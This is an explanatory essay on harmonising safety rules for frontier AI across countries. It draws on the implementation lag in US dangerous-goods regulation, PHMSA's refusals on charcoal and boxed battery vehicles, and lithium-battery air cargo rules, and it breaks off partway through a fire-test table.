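# Harmonising safety standards for frontier AI across national regulators and international bodies

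## What harmonisation, mutual recognition and delay mean

In safety regulation, harmonisation means making the rules of different countries the same, usually by basing them on one international text. Governments have done this for decades with aircraft, medicines and dangerous cargo, because these things cross borders and a regulator's powers mostly end at the border. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, raises the same problem. A company can train a model in one country, let a government institute in a second test it for dangerous abilities, and offer it to users almost everywhere on the same day. This raises the questions of whose safety rules apply to the model and whether a regulator in a third country has to accept the institute's results.

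By default, each country applies its own law to what people sell or use on its territory, so a product sold or used in several countries is in principle subject to all their rules at once. A regulator has to accept someone else's test only if its own law or a treaty requires it to. Governments have found several ways to improve on this, which are easy to confuse.

### Same rule, foreign checker, foreign rule

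Harmonisation means that countries adopt the same rule. For example, if two countries have copied their labelling rule from the UN Model Regulations, the United Nations' recommended rules for transporting dangerous goods, a chemical company can ship a drum of acid from one to the other with a single corrosion label. Harmonisation doesn't settle who checks compliance, so two regulators with identical rules can still each insist on their own inspection.

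Under mutual recognition, each regulator accepts the other's approvals, tests or inspections in place of its own. The trade agreement between the European Union and Canada has such a protocol, on "the Mutual Acceptance of the Results of Conformity Assessment", which is named in Lewik's *Article 42 Incorporation of the TBT Agreement*, a copy of one of the agreement's articles. Conformity assessment is testing, inspection or audit to show that a product or organisation meets a standard. Under an arrangement like this, a laboratory in Europe can test a machine against the Canadian rule, so the manufacturer does not have to pay for a second test in Canada. The Canadian rule can stay quite different from the European one, because Canada has given up only the requirement that a Canadian laboratory do the testing.

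Equivalence is a regulator's decision to treat compliance with a different rule as compliance with its own. Suppose one country requires chemical tanks to have a steel wall of a certain thickness, while its neighbour allows a thinner wall if the tank has a pressure-relief valve. The regulator in the stricter country might study the neighbour's tanks, conclude that they are about as unlikely to burst as tanks that meet its own rule, and let them in. Neither country has changed its rule, but the regulator has had to make an engineering judgement that could be wrong.

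People who write about AI policy often use "interoperability" to cover all of this. *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency*, written by Howell and Ifayemi for the non-profit Partnership on AI in late 2024, distinguishes two kinds. Policy interoperability is how closely the provisions of two frameworks align, so it covers both harmonisation and looser alignment. Institutional interoperability is how closely the work of two institutions aligns, and a high degree of it can allow mutual recognition. The paper adds that interoperability should not be a goal in itself, since its value depends on whether the shared requirements are any good.

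### How an international text gets national force

An international rule does not bind a company merely because an international body has published it. A state has to do something first.

One route is a treaty, which binds the states that ratify it under international law. In many countries, though, companies have no new duties until the legislature passes a statute. Howell and Ifayemi class the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights and democracy as a binding framework of this kind. Treaties can be slow to amend, so some use tacit acceptance, under which an amendment binds all parties on a set date unless enough of them object.

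Incorporation by reference is less ambitious and probably used more often. A regulator gives an outside standard legal force by citing a dated edition of it in a regulation, without reproducing the text. In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Incorporation by Reference* (2018) requires an agency to write to the Director of the Federal Register, the official who oversees the government's gazette, at least 20 working days before it submits the final rule for publication. The regulation must give the outside document's title, date, edition, author, publisher and identification number. It must also make clear that the document is a requirement, and explain where people can examine it and get copies.

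The most important provision here limits the incorporation to the edition that the Director approved and excludes later revisions. When the international body publishes a new edition, American law stays with the old one until the agency publishes a notice of the change and amends the Code. This appears to be current law. FindLaw's *§ 1.51.1 Policy*, updated in January 2025, has the same wording. The eCFR's *What is the proper language of incorporation?*, part of the government's online edition of the Code, gives December 2022 as the date of the last amendment to that title, in a version current to August 2026.

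Some delay is deliberate. When a regulation cites a dated edition of a standard, a later edition has no legal effect until the regulation is updated, which gives people a chance to comment and spot mistakes. A regulation could in theory cite "the latest edition, whatever it may be" and never fall behind, but then a committee meeting in Geneva could change American law in an afternoon, without anyone in the United States having had that chance.

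The remaining route is voluntary adoption, where a company follows a standard without being legally required to, perhaps because its customers ask for it. Most AI standards are voluntary. Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, describes the main standards bodies as led by industry and run by consensus, and says their standards are mostly voluntary but become binding if policymakers cite them in regulation. The two most established in AI are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), private organisations made up of national delegations, which run a joint sub-committee on AI.

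Fort points out two weaknesses in the ISO and IEC process. It is slow, and committees typically revise a standard every five years, although they can start sooner. ISO and IEC also earn royalties from their standards and keep most of them behind a paywall, which is in tension with the American requirement that an incorporated document be reasonably available to the people it affects.

### Why trade law favours international standards

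A country can keep out foreign goods without a tariff by writing a product rule that domestic firms happen to meet and foreign firms do not. The World Trade Organization (WTO), the body of governments that administers the main rules of international trade, has an Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade to limit this practice.

Article 2.4 of the WTO agreement covers technical regulations, which are mandatory rules about products. If a country needs such a regulation and a relevant international standard exists or is nearly finished, it "shall" use the standard, or the relevant parts of it, as a basis. Under Article 2.5, if a regulation serves a legitimate objective such as safety and follows the international standard, other members must presume that it is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade unless they can show otherwise. A government is therefore fairly safe from complaint if it copies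 the international text, but may have to defend a regulation it writes itself. Article 2.7, on equivalence, is much weaker. Members must give "positive consideration" to accepting each other's differing regulations as equivalent, but they don't have to accept them.

The exceptions are broad. A country need not use an international standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate for reaching its legitimate objective, for example because of its climate, its geography or a fundamental technological problem. For conformity assessment, the agreement lists further grounds, including national security and the protection of human health or safety. The WTO's *Technical barriers to trade* uses milder language than Article 2.4. It says the agreement strongly encourages members to use international standards, while recognising their right to pursue legitimate policy objectives. Given the exceptions,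 the milder description is perhaps closer to how much freedom a determined government has.

It is unclear how far these rules apply to frontier AI, for two reasons. First, the agreement covers products, and a model that customers reach over the internet looks more like a service, which falls under a different WTO agreement. Second, Article 2.4 applies only where a relevant standard exists or is about to. When Fort surveyed the field in 2024, the standards bodies had worked mainly on terminology and on AI in general, and much less on the safety of the most capable models. The joint ISO and IEC sub-committee had published documents on key concepts, the robustness of neural networks and risk management. These gave governments little international material on which to base a frontier safety law.

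### Measuring the delay

Implementation lag is the time between an international rule taking effect and a country's own law adopting it. The formula is the same for every case that follows:

implementation lag = date the national rule takes effect − date the international rule took effect

For example, if an international body's rule takes effect on 1 January 2025 and a country's matching regulation takes effect on 1 July 2026, the lag is 18 months. If the country had only published a proposal, the formula would have no end date. We could then report only the lag so far, which would be 21 months on 1 October 2026 and still growing. A proposal might become law next month or never, so the lag so far is a minimum and should not be averaged with completed lags.

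The measure does not include the years that the international body spent writing the rule, which can be longer than the lag itself. It also does not reflect how faithfully the national version copies the rule, so a country can have a lag of zero with a regulation that omits the difficult parts. A country that legislates before any international rule exists has no lag to measure, or a negative one if the international rule arrives later. Frontier AI has some such cases, including the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence.

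### What there is to regulate in frontier AI

If the frontier is defined as "the most capable models at a given time", a model can leave it simply because its competitors improve. Fort instead defines frontier systems by danger, as highly capable foundation models (large models that other products build on) that could have sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The two definitions mostly cover the same models today, but they could differ on an older model that is still dangerous though no longer among the most capable.

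Model weights are the numbers a model learned in training. They are stored in a very large file, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. Unlike a drum of acid, the weights can be in several countries at once, and a developer who has published them cannot recall them.

An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves. The testers might ask it to find a security hole in software, or watch whether it follows its instructions when nobody seems to be checking. A model that fails a dangerous task today may manage it after someone finds a better way to ask, so a pass is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds.

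A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which extra safeguards are required. One possible threshold is "gives a person without training substantial help in making a chemical weapon". Somebody then has to decide which evaluation result counts as substantial help, and two regulators could easily adopt the same wording but choose different results.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy linking capability thresholds to safeguards. It might commit the company to secure a model's weights more tightly, or to hold back its release, once the model crosses a threshold. The company can rewrite the policy unless a law attaches consequences to the text.

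### Should the rules be the same everywhere?

Common rules would close gaps between countries' safety standards. If one country has no threshold for dangerous biological abilities, a developer there can publish a model's weights without any check, and people in every other country can download them. Countries with stricter rules can enforce them only against developers within their reach. Common rules would also reduce repeated work. If ten regulators each design their own test for the same ability, a developer has to go through all ten, and the results may not be comparable. Howell and Ifayemi argue that consistent documentation, the written record of how a developer built and tested a model, would let auditors work across borders.

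A late-2024 comparison of documentation requirements in eight policy frameworks from the US, the EU, the UK and international bodies found no significant conflicts yet, because the frameworks had so little detail. The paper predicted that inconsistencies would appear once regulators filled in the details, above all under the EU AI Act, so the harm from mismatched documentation rules was still a forecast. It recommended that governments agree early on the capability thresholds that decide which models the rules cover. This seems right, because two countries can hardly share requirements if they apply them to different models.

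A common rule also spreads its mistakes to every country that adopts it. Suppose ten countries adopt one evaluation for dangerous chemical knowledge, and it underestimates what models know because the testers phrase their questions badly. All ten regulators will then clear the same dangerous model. If they had used ten different tests, one might well have caught it. But variety only protects people if the tests really differ and the regulators share their findings. If all ten regulators use the developer's own results, they are in effect relying on one test, even if their rules differ.

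The danger of a shared mistake is greatest where the science is least settled, and much of the science of AI is unsettled. Fort asks whether the research on a practice is mature enough to justify standardising it, and possibly enforcing it. By Fort's account, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology judged in 2024 that shared testing practices and incident response plans were ready for standardisation, but that methods for explaining a model's inner workings needed more basic research first. Howell and Ifayemi, who favour alignment, concede that experts do not agree on the best ways to manage AI risks. A common rule written before the science is settled may lock in a guess for years, because the revision cycle is slow.

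In a body that works by consensus, the least willing party can hold out until the text requires no more than that party already planned to do. Howell and Ifayemi warn against this "lowest common denominator" and want governments to align on best practice, but they don't have a way to make a reluctant government do so. A common minimum that leaves each country free to require more is a partial remedy. However, every extra national requirement brings back some of the duplicated testing, and where the WTO agreement applies, a country that goes beyond the international standard may lose the presumption in its favour under Article 2.5.

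## Dangerous goods: how UN model rules become national law

The transport of dangerous goods is one of the oldest cases of harmonisation and, in theory, one of the most successful. A diamond-shaped label with a flame on it means the same thing on a lorry in Poland as on a ship off Singapore, because the rules in both places come from the UN Model Regulations. But turning these recommendations into law takes years, and the national versions do not always match the original. In the United States, for example, Congress has told the government to keep its rules generally consistent with the international ones, and the government has recently been more than a year late in doing so.

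### One substance through the system

Charcoal is a good example because it is familiar and American and international regulators now disagree about it. The disagreement appears in *Hazardous Materials* (2026), a proposal from the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA) to update the US rules on transporting hazardous materials, the American term for dangerous goods.

Charcoal reacts slowly with oxygen in the air and gives off heat. The heat escapes from a small bag, but in a tightly packed shipping container it can build up until the charcoal catches fire without a spark.

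The shipper, usually the manufacturer or exporter, has to find out whether a particular charcoal is dangerous. The relevant test is N.4 in the Manual of Tests and Criteria, the United Nations' companion volume to the Model Regulations. A laboratory puts a 10-centimetre cube of charcoal in an oven at 140 °C for 24 hours. The result is positive if the charcoal ignites or gets more than 60 °C hotter than the oven. The laboratory then tries a 2.5-centimetre cube. A small cube loses heat more easily, so charcoal that still heats up at this size is more dangerous.

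If the result for the large cube is negative, American rules treat the charcoal as ordinary cargo. If it is positive, the shipper assigns a hazard class, which describes the kind of danger. There are nine classes, and self-heating charcoal belongs in Division 4.2, for substances liable to catch fire spontaneously. The packing group describes the degree of danger, with I for great, II for medium and III for minor. Charcoal that heats up even as a small cube goes into group II, and charcoal that does so only as a large cube generally goes into group III.

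The shipper also looks up the UN number, a four-digit code that the Model Regulations assign to a substance or family of substances. Ordinary charcoal is UN1361, "Carbon, animal or vegetable origin", and activated carbon, used in filters, is UN1362. A firefighter who cannot read the language on a burning container can still look up the number.

Usually no official checks the classification beforehand. Governments require prior approval only for goods where a mistake could be catastrophic, such as new explosives and many organic peroxides (unstable chemicals used to make plastics). The approval comes from the competent authority, the national body responsible under international rules. In the United States, this is PHMSA for most hazardous materials. The American regulations also include a table of organic peroxide formulations that companies can ship without prior approval, and the 2026 proposal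 would add three to it.

The company that makes a bag, box or drum is responsible for testing the design by dropping and stacking samples. It then prints a code on every package it sells. An X in the code means the design passed the tests for all three packing groups, a Y means groups II and III, and a Z means group III only. American rules let the manufacturer certify the results itself, while many other countries require the competent authority to approve the design. The shipper still has to choose a suitable package and close it properly.

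After packing the charcoal, the shipper marks the package with the UN number and official shipping name, adds the diamond label for Division 4.2 and fills in a shipping paper. The paper lists the UN number, name, class, packing group and quantity, and the shipper signs a statement that these details are correct. Emergency response information explaining what to do in a fire or spill must travel with the goods. American rules also require a telephone number that somebody will answer while the shipment is moving.

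The carrier checks the paper against the packages before accepting them. Under American rules, a ship's crew may stow UN1361 on or below deck but must keep it as cool as reasonably practicable and away from sources of heat. Government inspectors mostly check later, by opening a sample of shipments. In the United States, five agencies share this work: PHMSA, the Coast Guard, and the federal regulators of railways, aviation and road haulage.

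This system depends heavily on the shipper's honesty and competence, because every later step relies on the first classification. If the shipper wrongly decides that the charcoal is harmless, nobody labels the package, and the ship's crew do not know to keep it away from the engine room.

### From Geneva to national law

The UN Sub-Committee of Experts on the Transport of Dangerous Goods meets in Geneva and revises the Model Regulations every two years. It is discussing the 25th edition at four meetings in 2025 and 2026, the last of which runs from 23 November to 1 December 2026. Countries may start applying that edition on 1 January 2029, according to PHMSA's notice of public meetings, *Hazardous Materials* (2026). If a government suggested a change at the first of these meetings, no carrier will have to follow it until more than three years later, and that delay does not count as implementation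 lag.

The long preparation gives companies time to object. PHMSA holds a public meeting about five weeks before each session, where American shippers can comment on the proposals. It also sends people to Geneva to argue for standards that resemble the existing American rules. PHMSA therefore helps to write the text that it responds to a few years later.

Carriers usually follow a rulebook specific to their mode of transport rather than the Model Regulations themselves, because a fire in an aircraft over the ocean calls for different precautions from a fire in a lorry. For air transport, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, publishes the Technical Instructions for the Safe Transport of Dangerous Goods by Air. A new edition takes effect on 1 January of every odd-numbered year, and the main treaty on civil aviation commits governments to applying it.

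European countries have an agreement for roads (ADR) and matching regulations for railways (RID). Both are updated every two years in step with the UN text, and companies get a few months to change over. EU law requires member states to apply them to domestic journeys too, so a lorry driver going from Lyon to Marseille follows the same rules as one going from Lyon to Milan.

Ships follow the International Maritime Dangerous Goods (IMDG) Code, which the International Maritime Organization (IMO) maintains. The SOLAS treaty on safety at sea makes the code binding, and governments amend the code by tacit acceptance. The IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopts an amendment and sets a date on which it will count as accepted. The amendment takes effect six months after that date unless objections come in time from more than a third of the treaty's parties, or from parties that together have at least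 half of the world's merchant tonnage. It then binds every party that did not object. Under the older procedure, two-thirds of the parties had to accept an amendment expressly, which could take years.

The current text, Amendment 42-24, was adopted in May 2024, according to BIMCO's *IMDG Code AMDT 42-24* (2024), a summary from an association of shipowners. Governments could apply it voluntarily from 1 January 2025, and it became mandatory on 1 January 2026. The IMO's *IMDG Code* page also gives both January dates.

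A footnote in PHMSA's 2026 proposal puts both dates a year earlier, with voluntary use from January 2024 and mandatory use from January 2025. This must be a mistake, since the IMO had not yet adopted the amendment in January 2024. The error makes PHMSA look slower than it was. PHMSA published its proposal about six weeks after the sea rules became mandatory, but the footnote's dates imply a gap of more than 13 months.

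PHMSA must amend the Hazardous Materials Regulations (49 CFR parts 171 to 180) to adopt a new edition in the United States. Its predecessor rewrote the regulations in 1990 to bring them closer to the UN text, and PHMSA has updated them regularly since, partly by changing their own tables and provisions and partly by incorporating outside texts by reference. The UN text is free online, but the air and sea codes cost money, so PHMSA lets people read them at its Washington headquarters during the comment period.

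By PHMSA's account, section 5120 of title 49 of the US Code requires the Secretary of Transportation to keep domestic rules generally consistent with the latest international standards. The duty has no deadline, and it has exceptions for standards that are unnecessary or unsafe and for cases where a stricter domestic rule is in the public interest. The exception for unnecessary standards gives PHMSA wide discretion, because a regulator with a good domestic safety record could call almost any tightening of the rules unnecessary.

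### How late the United States is

Delays are easiest to measure in the air rules, because each edition of the Technical Instructions takes effect on a single day. PHMSA issued its *Hazardous Materials* (2006), the final rule for the 2007 editions, three days before they took effect. PHMSA's *Hazardous Materials* (2013) had an on-time effective date of 1 January but did not appear in the Federal Register until 7 January. PHMSA's *Hazardous Materials* (2017) was three months late.

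The next two rules in the table came much later. The first adopted the 2021–2022 air edition, among other texts, according to the compliance publisher J. J. Keller, and was published on 26 July 2022, according to NIST, the US standards institute. PHMSA proposed the second, under the docket name HM-215Q, on 30 May 2023 and made it effective on 10 May 2024, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *Review PHMSA Publishes HMR* (2024). The rule for the 2025–2026 editions is HM-215R, the proposal involved in the charcoal dispute.

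| Air edition | In effect internationally | US rule | Implementation lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007–2008 | 1 January 2007 | Published 29 December 2006 | None, or very little |
| 2013–2014 | 1 January 2013 | Published 7 January 2013, effective 1 January 2013 | None on paper |
| 2017–2018 | 1 January 2017 | Published and effective 30 March 2017 | 3 months |
| 2021–2022 | 1 January 2021 | Published 26 July 2022 | At least 18 months |
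| 2023–2024 | 1 January 2023 | Published 10 April 2024, effective 10 May 2024 | 16 months |
| 2025–2026 | 1 January 2025 | Proposed 10 February 2026, not final | 21 months so far, on 1 October 2026 |

Each edition lasts two years, so a lag of 16 or 18 months covers most of that time. Between January 2021 and September 2026, the American regulations cited the current air edition for at most 13 of the 69 months.

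The lag is shorter for the sea rules because governments can apply each amendment voluntarily for a year before it becomes mandatory. Counting from the mandatory date, HM-215R was nine months late on 1 October 2026. Britain was on time. *MIN 715 (M) carriage of cargoes*, a British government notice to the shipping industry, gives 1 January 2026 as the mandatory date both internationally and in the UK. Working from an international text therefore does not make long delays unavoidable.

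The 2027 air edition will probably take effect before HM-215R is final. PHMSA's web page for the rule, *Hazardous Materials*, still listed it as a proposal in May 2026, and no final rule seems to have followed by early October. PHMSA did publish a separate set of final hazardous materials rules on 4 August 2026, one of which aligns the American definition of an aerosol with international standards, according to J. J. Keller's *PHMSA finalizes HM-268 series of rules* (2026).

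PHMSA took 316 days to get from the HM-215Q proposal to the final rule. At the same speed, it would publish HM-215R on 23 December 2026. With the same 30-day wait, the rule would take effect on 22 January 2027, three weeks after the air edition it adopts had expired. PHMSA has worked faster before, taking less than five months from proposal to publication for the 2013 rule, but HM-215R has already taken longer than that. The sea half of HM-215R would stay useful for longer because, if the IMO keeps to its usual pattern, the next amendment will be voluntary in 2027 and ships can keep using Amendment 42-24 until 2028.

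It is not clear why the delays grew. The docket number of HM-215R dates from 2023, so PHMSA seems to have opened the file more than a year before the new editions took effect. The proposal has 15 headings of legal and regulatory analysis, including energy policy, paperwork, privacy and consultation with tribal governments. Preparing all this for a routine update must take time, but agencies had to do many of the same analyses when PHMSA was punctual.

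The delay has some use. Chemical Facility Security News reported that PHMSA responded to public comments by changing HM-215Q's provisions on gas mixtures containing fluorine, large containers made from recycled plastic, and the dates for phasing out old standards.

But a late rule can also leave a known danger out of the regulations. New tests and incident data have shown that tetramethylammonium hydroxide, a corrosive chemical used to make computer chips, is also toxic. The international codes already reflect this, and HM-215R would change the American classifications to match. Until PHMSA finishes the rule, the American table will lack the new toxic classifications, and a worker dealing with a leak may prepare for burns but not poisoning.

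The United States sometimes adopts a rule before the UN does. The 23rd edition of the Model Regulations requires manufacturers to put the packaging code on a non-removable part of the package, such as the body of a drum rather than its lid. PHMSA's predecessor introduced this requirement in 2000. The international text allows the old practice until the end of 2026, but PHMSA expects to omit this grace period because American manufacturers have had to comply for more than 20 years.

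### How trade continues during the delay

An airline flying chemicals from Frankfurt to Chicago in 2026 has to follow the 2025–2026 Technical Instructions, while the American regulations still cite the 2023–2024 edition. If inspectors in Chicago enforced those regulations strictly, they could penalise the airline for following the newer edition. PHMSA prevents this with a standing permission and a temporary promise not to penalise airlines for it.

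Section 171.22 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Authorization and conditions for the use of international standards and regulations*, gives companies standing permission to ship under the air or sea codes, Canada's rules or the international rules on radioactive material, in place of much of the American rulebook. The United States grants this form of equivalence without asking for anything in return. Companies can use the permission for domestic shipments as well as international ones, as PHMSA explained in the Federal Register when it reorganised the provisions. Some American requirements still apply, including registration with the government and general packaging rules for exports.

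Carriers have a practical reason to prefer the international codes. Those that follow them can train their staff in one set of requirements, which reduces the chance of mistakes, as the US government observed in a 2003 rule adopting new editions of the codes (Federal Register, 2003).

Section 171.22, however, covers only the editions that the regulations cite by date. PHMSA deals with this limitation by announcing that it will not penalise conduct its written rules do not yet allow, a practice called enforcement discretion.

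It did so on 9 December 2024 in PHMSA's *Notice Of Enforcement Policy Regarding International Standards* (2024), three weeks before the new air edition took effect. All five enforcement agencies promised not to take action against companies that follow the 2025–2026 Technical Instructions when at least part of the journey is by air, or Amendment 42-24 when at least part is by sea. The promise lasts until PHMSA withdraws or changes it.

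For road and rail the promise is narrower. Companies may use the new descriptions on shipping papers and the new marks and labels on packages, as long as emergency response information that meets American rules goes with the shipment. A company sending a chemical by lorry from Ohio to Texas, with no air or sea leg, can use the new label, but the notice does not let it use a package that only the new codes allow. PHMSA also made an exception for certain fire-suppression devices, which still need its approval before shipment.

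The notice is the third in a row. PHMSA issued one in October 2020 and withdrew it in the 2022 rule, then issued another in November 2022 and withdrew it in HM-215Q. PHMSA needs this temporary measure for every edition, so it has become a regular part of the system. *HM-215 Enforcement Policy*, a page from a training company called The Compliance Center, describes how an earlier notice relieved shippers' concerns. The American rules still cited the 2019–2020 air edition at the time, and shippers were worried because the editions named in the regulations had gone out of date.

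This works well enough for trade, but it weakens the argument for waiting so that the public can comment first. Companies could use the new editions from the start of 2025, but PHMSA did not ask the public about them until February 2026. The comments still matter to anyone the final rule would force to change. In the meantime, two shippers can legally or semi-legally send the same chemical under different descriptions, and emergency crews have to recognise both descriptions.

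The notice also makes the economic cost of the delay hard to judge. PHMSA's parent department, the U.S. Department of Transportation, estimated in *New International Harmonization Rule Will Help Speed Up the Movement of Goods* (2022) that the 2022 rule would save $250 million in shipping costs over ten years. If the savings arrived evenly, a delay of a year and a half would cost almost $40 million. The true figure is probably much lower, because companies could already do much of what the rule allowed.

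### The charcoal refusal

PHMSA can cite an edition without adopting all of it. HM-215R would add Amendment 42-24 of the IMDG Code to the list of codes that companies may use under section 171.22, but PHMSA wants to keep the amendment's new charcoal provisions out of its own regulations. The stricter treatment of charcoal would then be optional in the United States but compulsory on ships that follow the IMDG Code.

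The old sea rules had several exceptions for charcoal. Charcoal that passed Test N.4 could travel as ordinary cargo, and a separate provision allowed UN1361 to travel in bags inside a closed container. Amendment 42-24 removes these exceptions. Charcoal made by heating organic material such as wood, bone or coconut shell is now subject to the code even if it passes the test. The new provision also requires precautions such as periodic monitoring and 14 days of weathering, which gives fresh charcoal time to react with the air before it travels.

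The IMO made the change after charcoal caught fire by itself on several ships. According to PHMSA, the IMO concluded that shippers could not apply the old exceptions properly, because people often make charcoal in small piles at remote sites, and a single consignment may mix charcoal from many of them. Since each pile may be burned at a different temperature and packed on a different day, even an accurate laboratory test of one pile is weak evidence about the next, and better test equipment would not fix this sampling problem.

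PHMSA refuses because it knows of no safety incidents in the United States that would justify giving up the test. It also thinks the new rules mainly address loose bulk charcoal, which it considers unlikely to be shipped to or from the country, and it objects that they would cover the small bags people buy for grilling as well. Manufacturers would have to pay for new handling and packaging without, in PHMSA's view, a matching gain in safety.

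PHMSA's point about loose bulk is doubtful. BIMCO's *Charcoal shipment in packaged form* (2024) explains that the amendment does not affect charcoal carried as solid bulk, which a different code covers. It adds that an incident-reporting network and marine insurers have revised their guidelines on carrying charcoal in containers to reflect the changes. PHMSA may mean charcoal poured loose into a container, which the IMDG Code does cover. But if containers of packaged charcoal are a large part of the concern, bags of barbecue charcoal are much more relevant to the problem than PHMSA suggests.

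The lack of American incidents is better evidence. It may well show that charcoal is safe on American roads, where a driver can pull over and call the fire brigade, but it is less informative about a container that spends five weeks at sea underneath other containers. American factories may also make a more uniform product than charcoal burners at remote sites do, in which case Test N.4 would work better for American charcoal. This would be a strong argument for an American exception, but PHMSA does not make it when explaining its refusal.

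PHMSA expects no commercial hardship, because section 171.22 already lets companies ship charcoal packed to the IMDG standard. This is true for imports, which can arrive with the international label and continue by lorry, but American exporters have a harder time. A pallet that passed the test is ordinary cargo on the way to the port. At the quayside it becomes UN1361, which requires a dangerous goods declaration, a label and 14 days of weathering before the pallet reaches the port. An exporter who knows only the American rule will find this out when the shipping line rejects the container or, worse, will ship the charcoal undeclared without the line noticing.

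### The boxed vehicle refusal

The other refusal concerns vehicles that run on lithium or sodium batteries. The 23rd edition of the Model Regulations and Amendment 42-24 contain a new Special Provision 405, which exempts these vehicles from marks and labels unless packaging, a crate or something similar hides them. A scooter therefore needs a label in a closed cardboard box but not on a pallet. The air rules have a similar provision.

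PHMSA reports the IMO's reasons for charcoal but not for this provision, though they are fairly easy to guess. People can recognise a scooter and guess that it has a battery, but they can't see what is inside a closed box. A lithium battery fire is hard to put out, so a warehouse worker or firefighter would want to know about the battery before getting close.

PHMSA replies that the labels may be unnecessary. It cites doubts raised in international working groups and the wide range of consumer goods that would need new marks, including lawn mowers, motorcycles and wheelchairs. It wants further evaluation and asks the public how labelling would help. This refusal is weaker than the one on charcoal, because PHMSA does not claim to know that the labels are useless, and good comments could presumably change its mind.

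The loss of uniformity depends on where a manufacturer sells. One that exports electric lawn mowers will probably print the label on every box, including those sold in the United States, because running two packing lines would cost more than printing the extra labels. A manufacturer that ships only by road within the United States can leave it off. An American warehouse may then hold labelled and unlabelled boxes containing the same kind of battery. Firefighters there could not assume that an unlabelled box contains no battery, which makes the labels on the other boxes less useful too.

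## Lithium batteries on aircraft: a hazard that outran the rules

A fire in a shipment of lithium batteries can bring down an aircraft, so a late rule on them is more serious than a late label from PHMSA, which leaves warehouse workers with two labels to recognise for a while. ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, banned lithium-ion batteries as cargo on passenger aircraft in 2016, ten years after a suspected battery fire destroyed a cargo aircraft in Philadelphia. The United States did not write the ban into its own regulations until 2019. For four years before the ban, an American law had largely prevented US regulators from adopting stricter rules than ICAO's.

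### How one cell sets off the rest

Lithium metal batteries, such as coin cells, are mostly non-rechargeable, while lithium-ion batteries are rechargeable and power phones, laptops and tools. Factories made about 3 billion lithium-ion cells in 2007 and more than 7 billion in 2017, according to PHMSA's *Hazardous Materials Enhanced Safety Provisions for Lithium Batteries Transported by Aircraft* (2019), the American rule that adopted the ban. The rule also describes the main fire tests.

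Both kinds of battery can go into thermal runaway, a chain reaction in which a cell heats itself and releases its stored energy. A short circuit, a manufacturing defect, rough handling or outside heat can start it. The cell can reach 760 °C and vents flammable, toxic gas. A fire of 232 °C is enough to send lithium-ion cells into runaway, so one faulty cell can set off the whole box and then the boxes around it.

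Aircraft fire protection works poorly against thermal runaway in lithium batteries. In the cargo hold of a passenger jet, the crew can release Halon 1301, a gas that puts out flames. On cargo aircraft, crews mainly depressurise the deck to starve a fire of oxygen. Neither method removes the heat that spreads thermal runaway from cell to cell.

The gas is a separate danger. A cargo compartment can withstand a pressure difference of only about 1 pound per square inch. In tests by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, igniting the gas from six or seven fully charged cells raised the pressure by 1.2 pounds per square inch. At half charge, it took 20 cells. Such a pulse can dislodge the compartment's pressure-relief panels. The Halon then leaks away, and the fire can spread to the rest of the aircraft.

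### Three cargo aircraft lost

The Philadelphia fire, on 7 February 2006, destroyed the aircraft and much of its cargo, but nobody died. PHMSA lists lithium-ion batteries as the suspected cause. (Another passage in the same rule puts the accident in 2007, which is a mistake.)

UPS Airlines Flight 6, a Boeing 747, left Dubai for Cologne on 3 September 2010. Twenty-two minutes into the flight, at about 32,000 feet, the crew reported a fire warning, according to World Airline News' *The GCAA of the United Arab Emirates issues its final accident report* (2013). Smoke filled the cockpit, and the aircraft crashed as the two pilots tried to return to Dubai, killing both.

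Investigators in the United Arab Emirates published their final report in July 2013. They concluded "with reasonable certainty" that the fire began in cargo containing lithium batteries, but could not say what set it off, according to Arab News' *Probe links lithium battery to Dubai UPS crash*. A passage quoted in Gulf News' *UPS cargo plane crash in Dubai caused by lithium batteries* suggests that they worked partly by elimination, since they saw nothing in the cargo except batteries and devices containing them that could have started or fed such a fire.

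No shipper had declared any hazardous material on the flight, as McLaughlin noted in a paper for an ICAO panel, so the paperwork gave the pilots no warning. Yet at least three shipments contained lithium-ion packs that belonged in Class 9 (miscellaneous dangerous goods), according to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 747-44AF (SCD) N571UP, Friday 3 September 2010*.

On 28 July 2011, another 747 cargo aircraft crashed into the sea off South Korea, killing its two pilots. Korean investigators attributed the crash to a fire on or near two pallets of hazardous materials, which included lithium-ion batteries for hybrid cars but also flammable liquids. Fires like these destroy most of the evidence, so regulators have had to rely on laboratory tests to learn how batteries behave.

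### What the fire tests found

The FAA had started testing before any of these accidents. In 2004 its Technical Center found that burning lithium metal batteries sprayed molten lithium that could pierce the lining of a cargo compartment, and that Halon was ineffective against them. PHMSA's predecessor, RSPA, responded that December with *Hazardous Materials; Prohibition on the Transportation of Primary Lithium Batteries and Cells*, which banned non-rechargeable lithium batteries as cargo on passenger aircraft. ICAO later adopted the same ban, which was in its 2015–2016 rules.

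Tests on lithium-ion cells in 2006 were more reassuring. The cells kept venting gas in the heat but did not ignite while Halon was present. But the early tests used small numbers of cells, and tests with fuller boxes gave worse results.

In 2010 the FAA tested an ordinary fibreboard shipping box for 100 lithium-ion cells, each slightly larger than an AA battery. The agency replaced one cell with an electric heater to imitate a cell in thermal runaway. The box began to smoke after 8 minutes, caught fire after 11 and burned for 45 minutes, until no cells were left. Fibreglass separators did not stop the spread, and separators coated with foil or fire-resistant paint only delayed it. A tougher outer package, designed for chemical oxygen generators, contained the fire but let out smoke and fumes.

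The FAA also tested Halon on the 100-cell box, flooding the chamber to a 6 percent concentration when open flames first appeared. The flames went out and stayed out, but thermal runaway spread through the box until it had consumed every cell.

Larger tests used 5,000 cells at about 40 percent charge, surrounded by cardboard boxes of shredded paper. Flames escaped from under fire containment covers. Fire-resistant containers, which are supposed to smother a fire, trapped the vented gas, and it exploded when only a small fraction of the cells had gone into thermal runaway.

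Reducing the charge worked much better. The FAA tested one common type of cell at five levels of charge, with these results:

| State of charge | Result | Peak temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (two tests) | Cell exploded both times | 554 °C |
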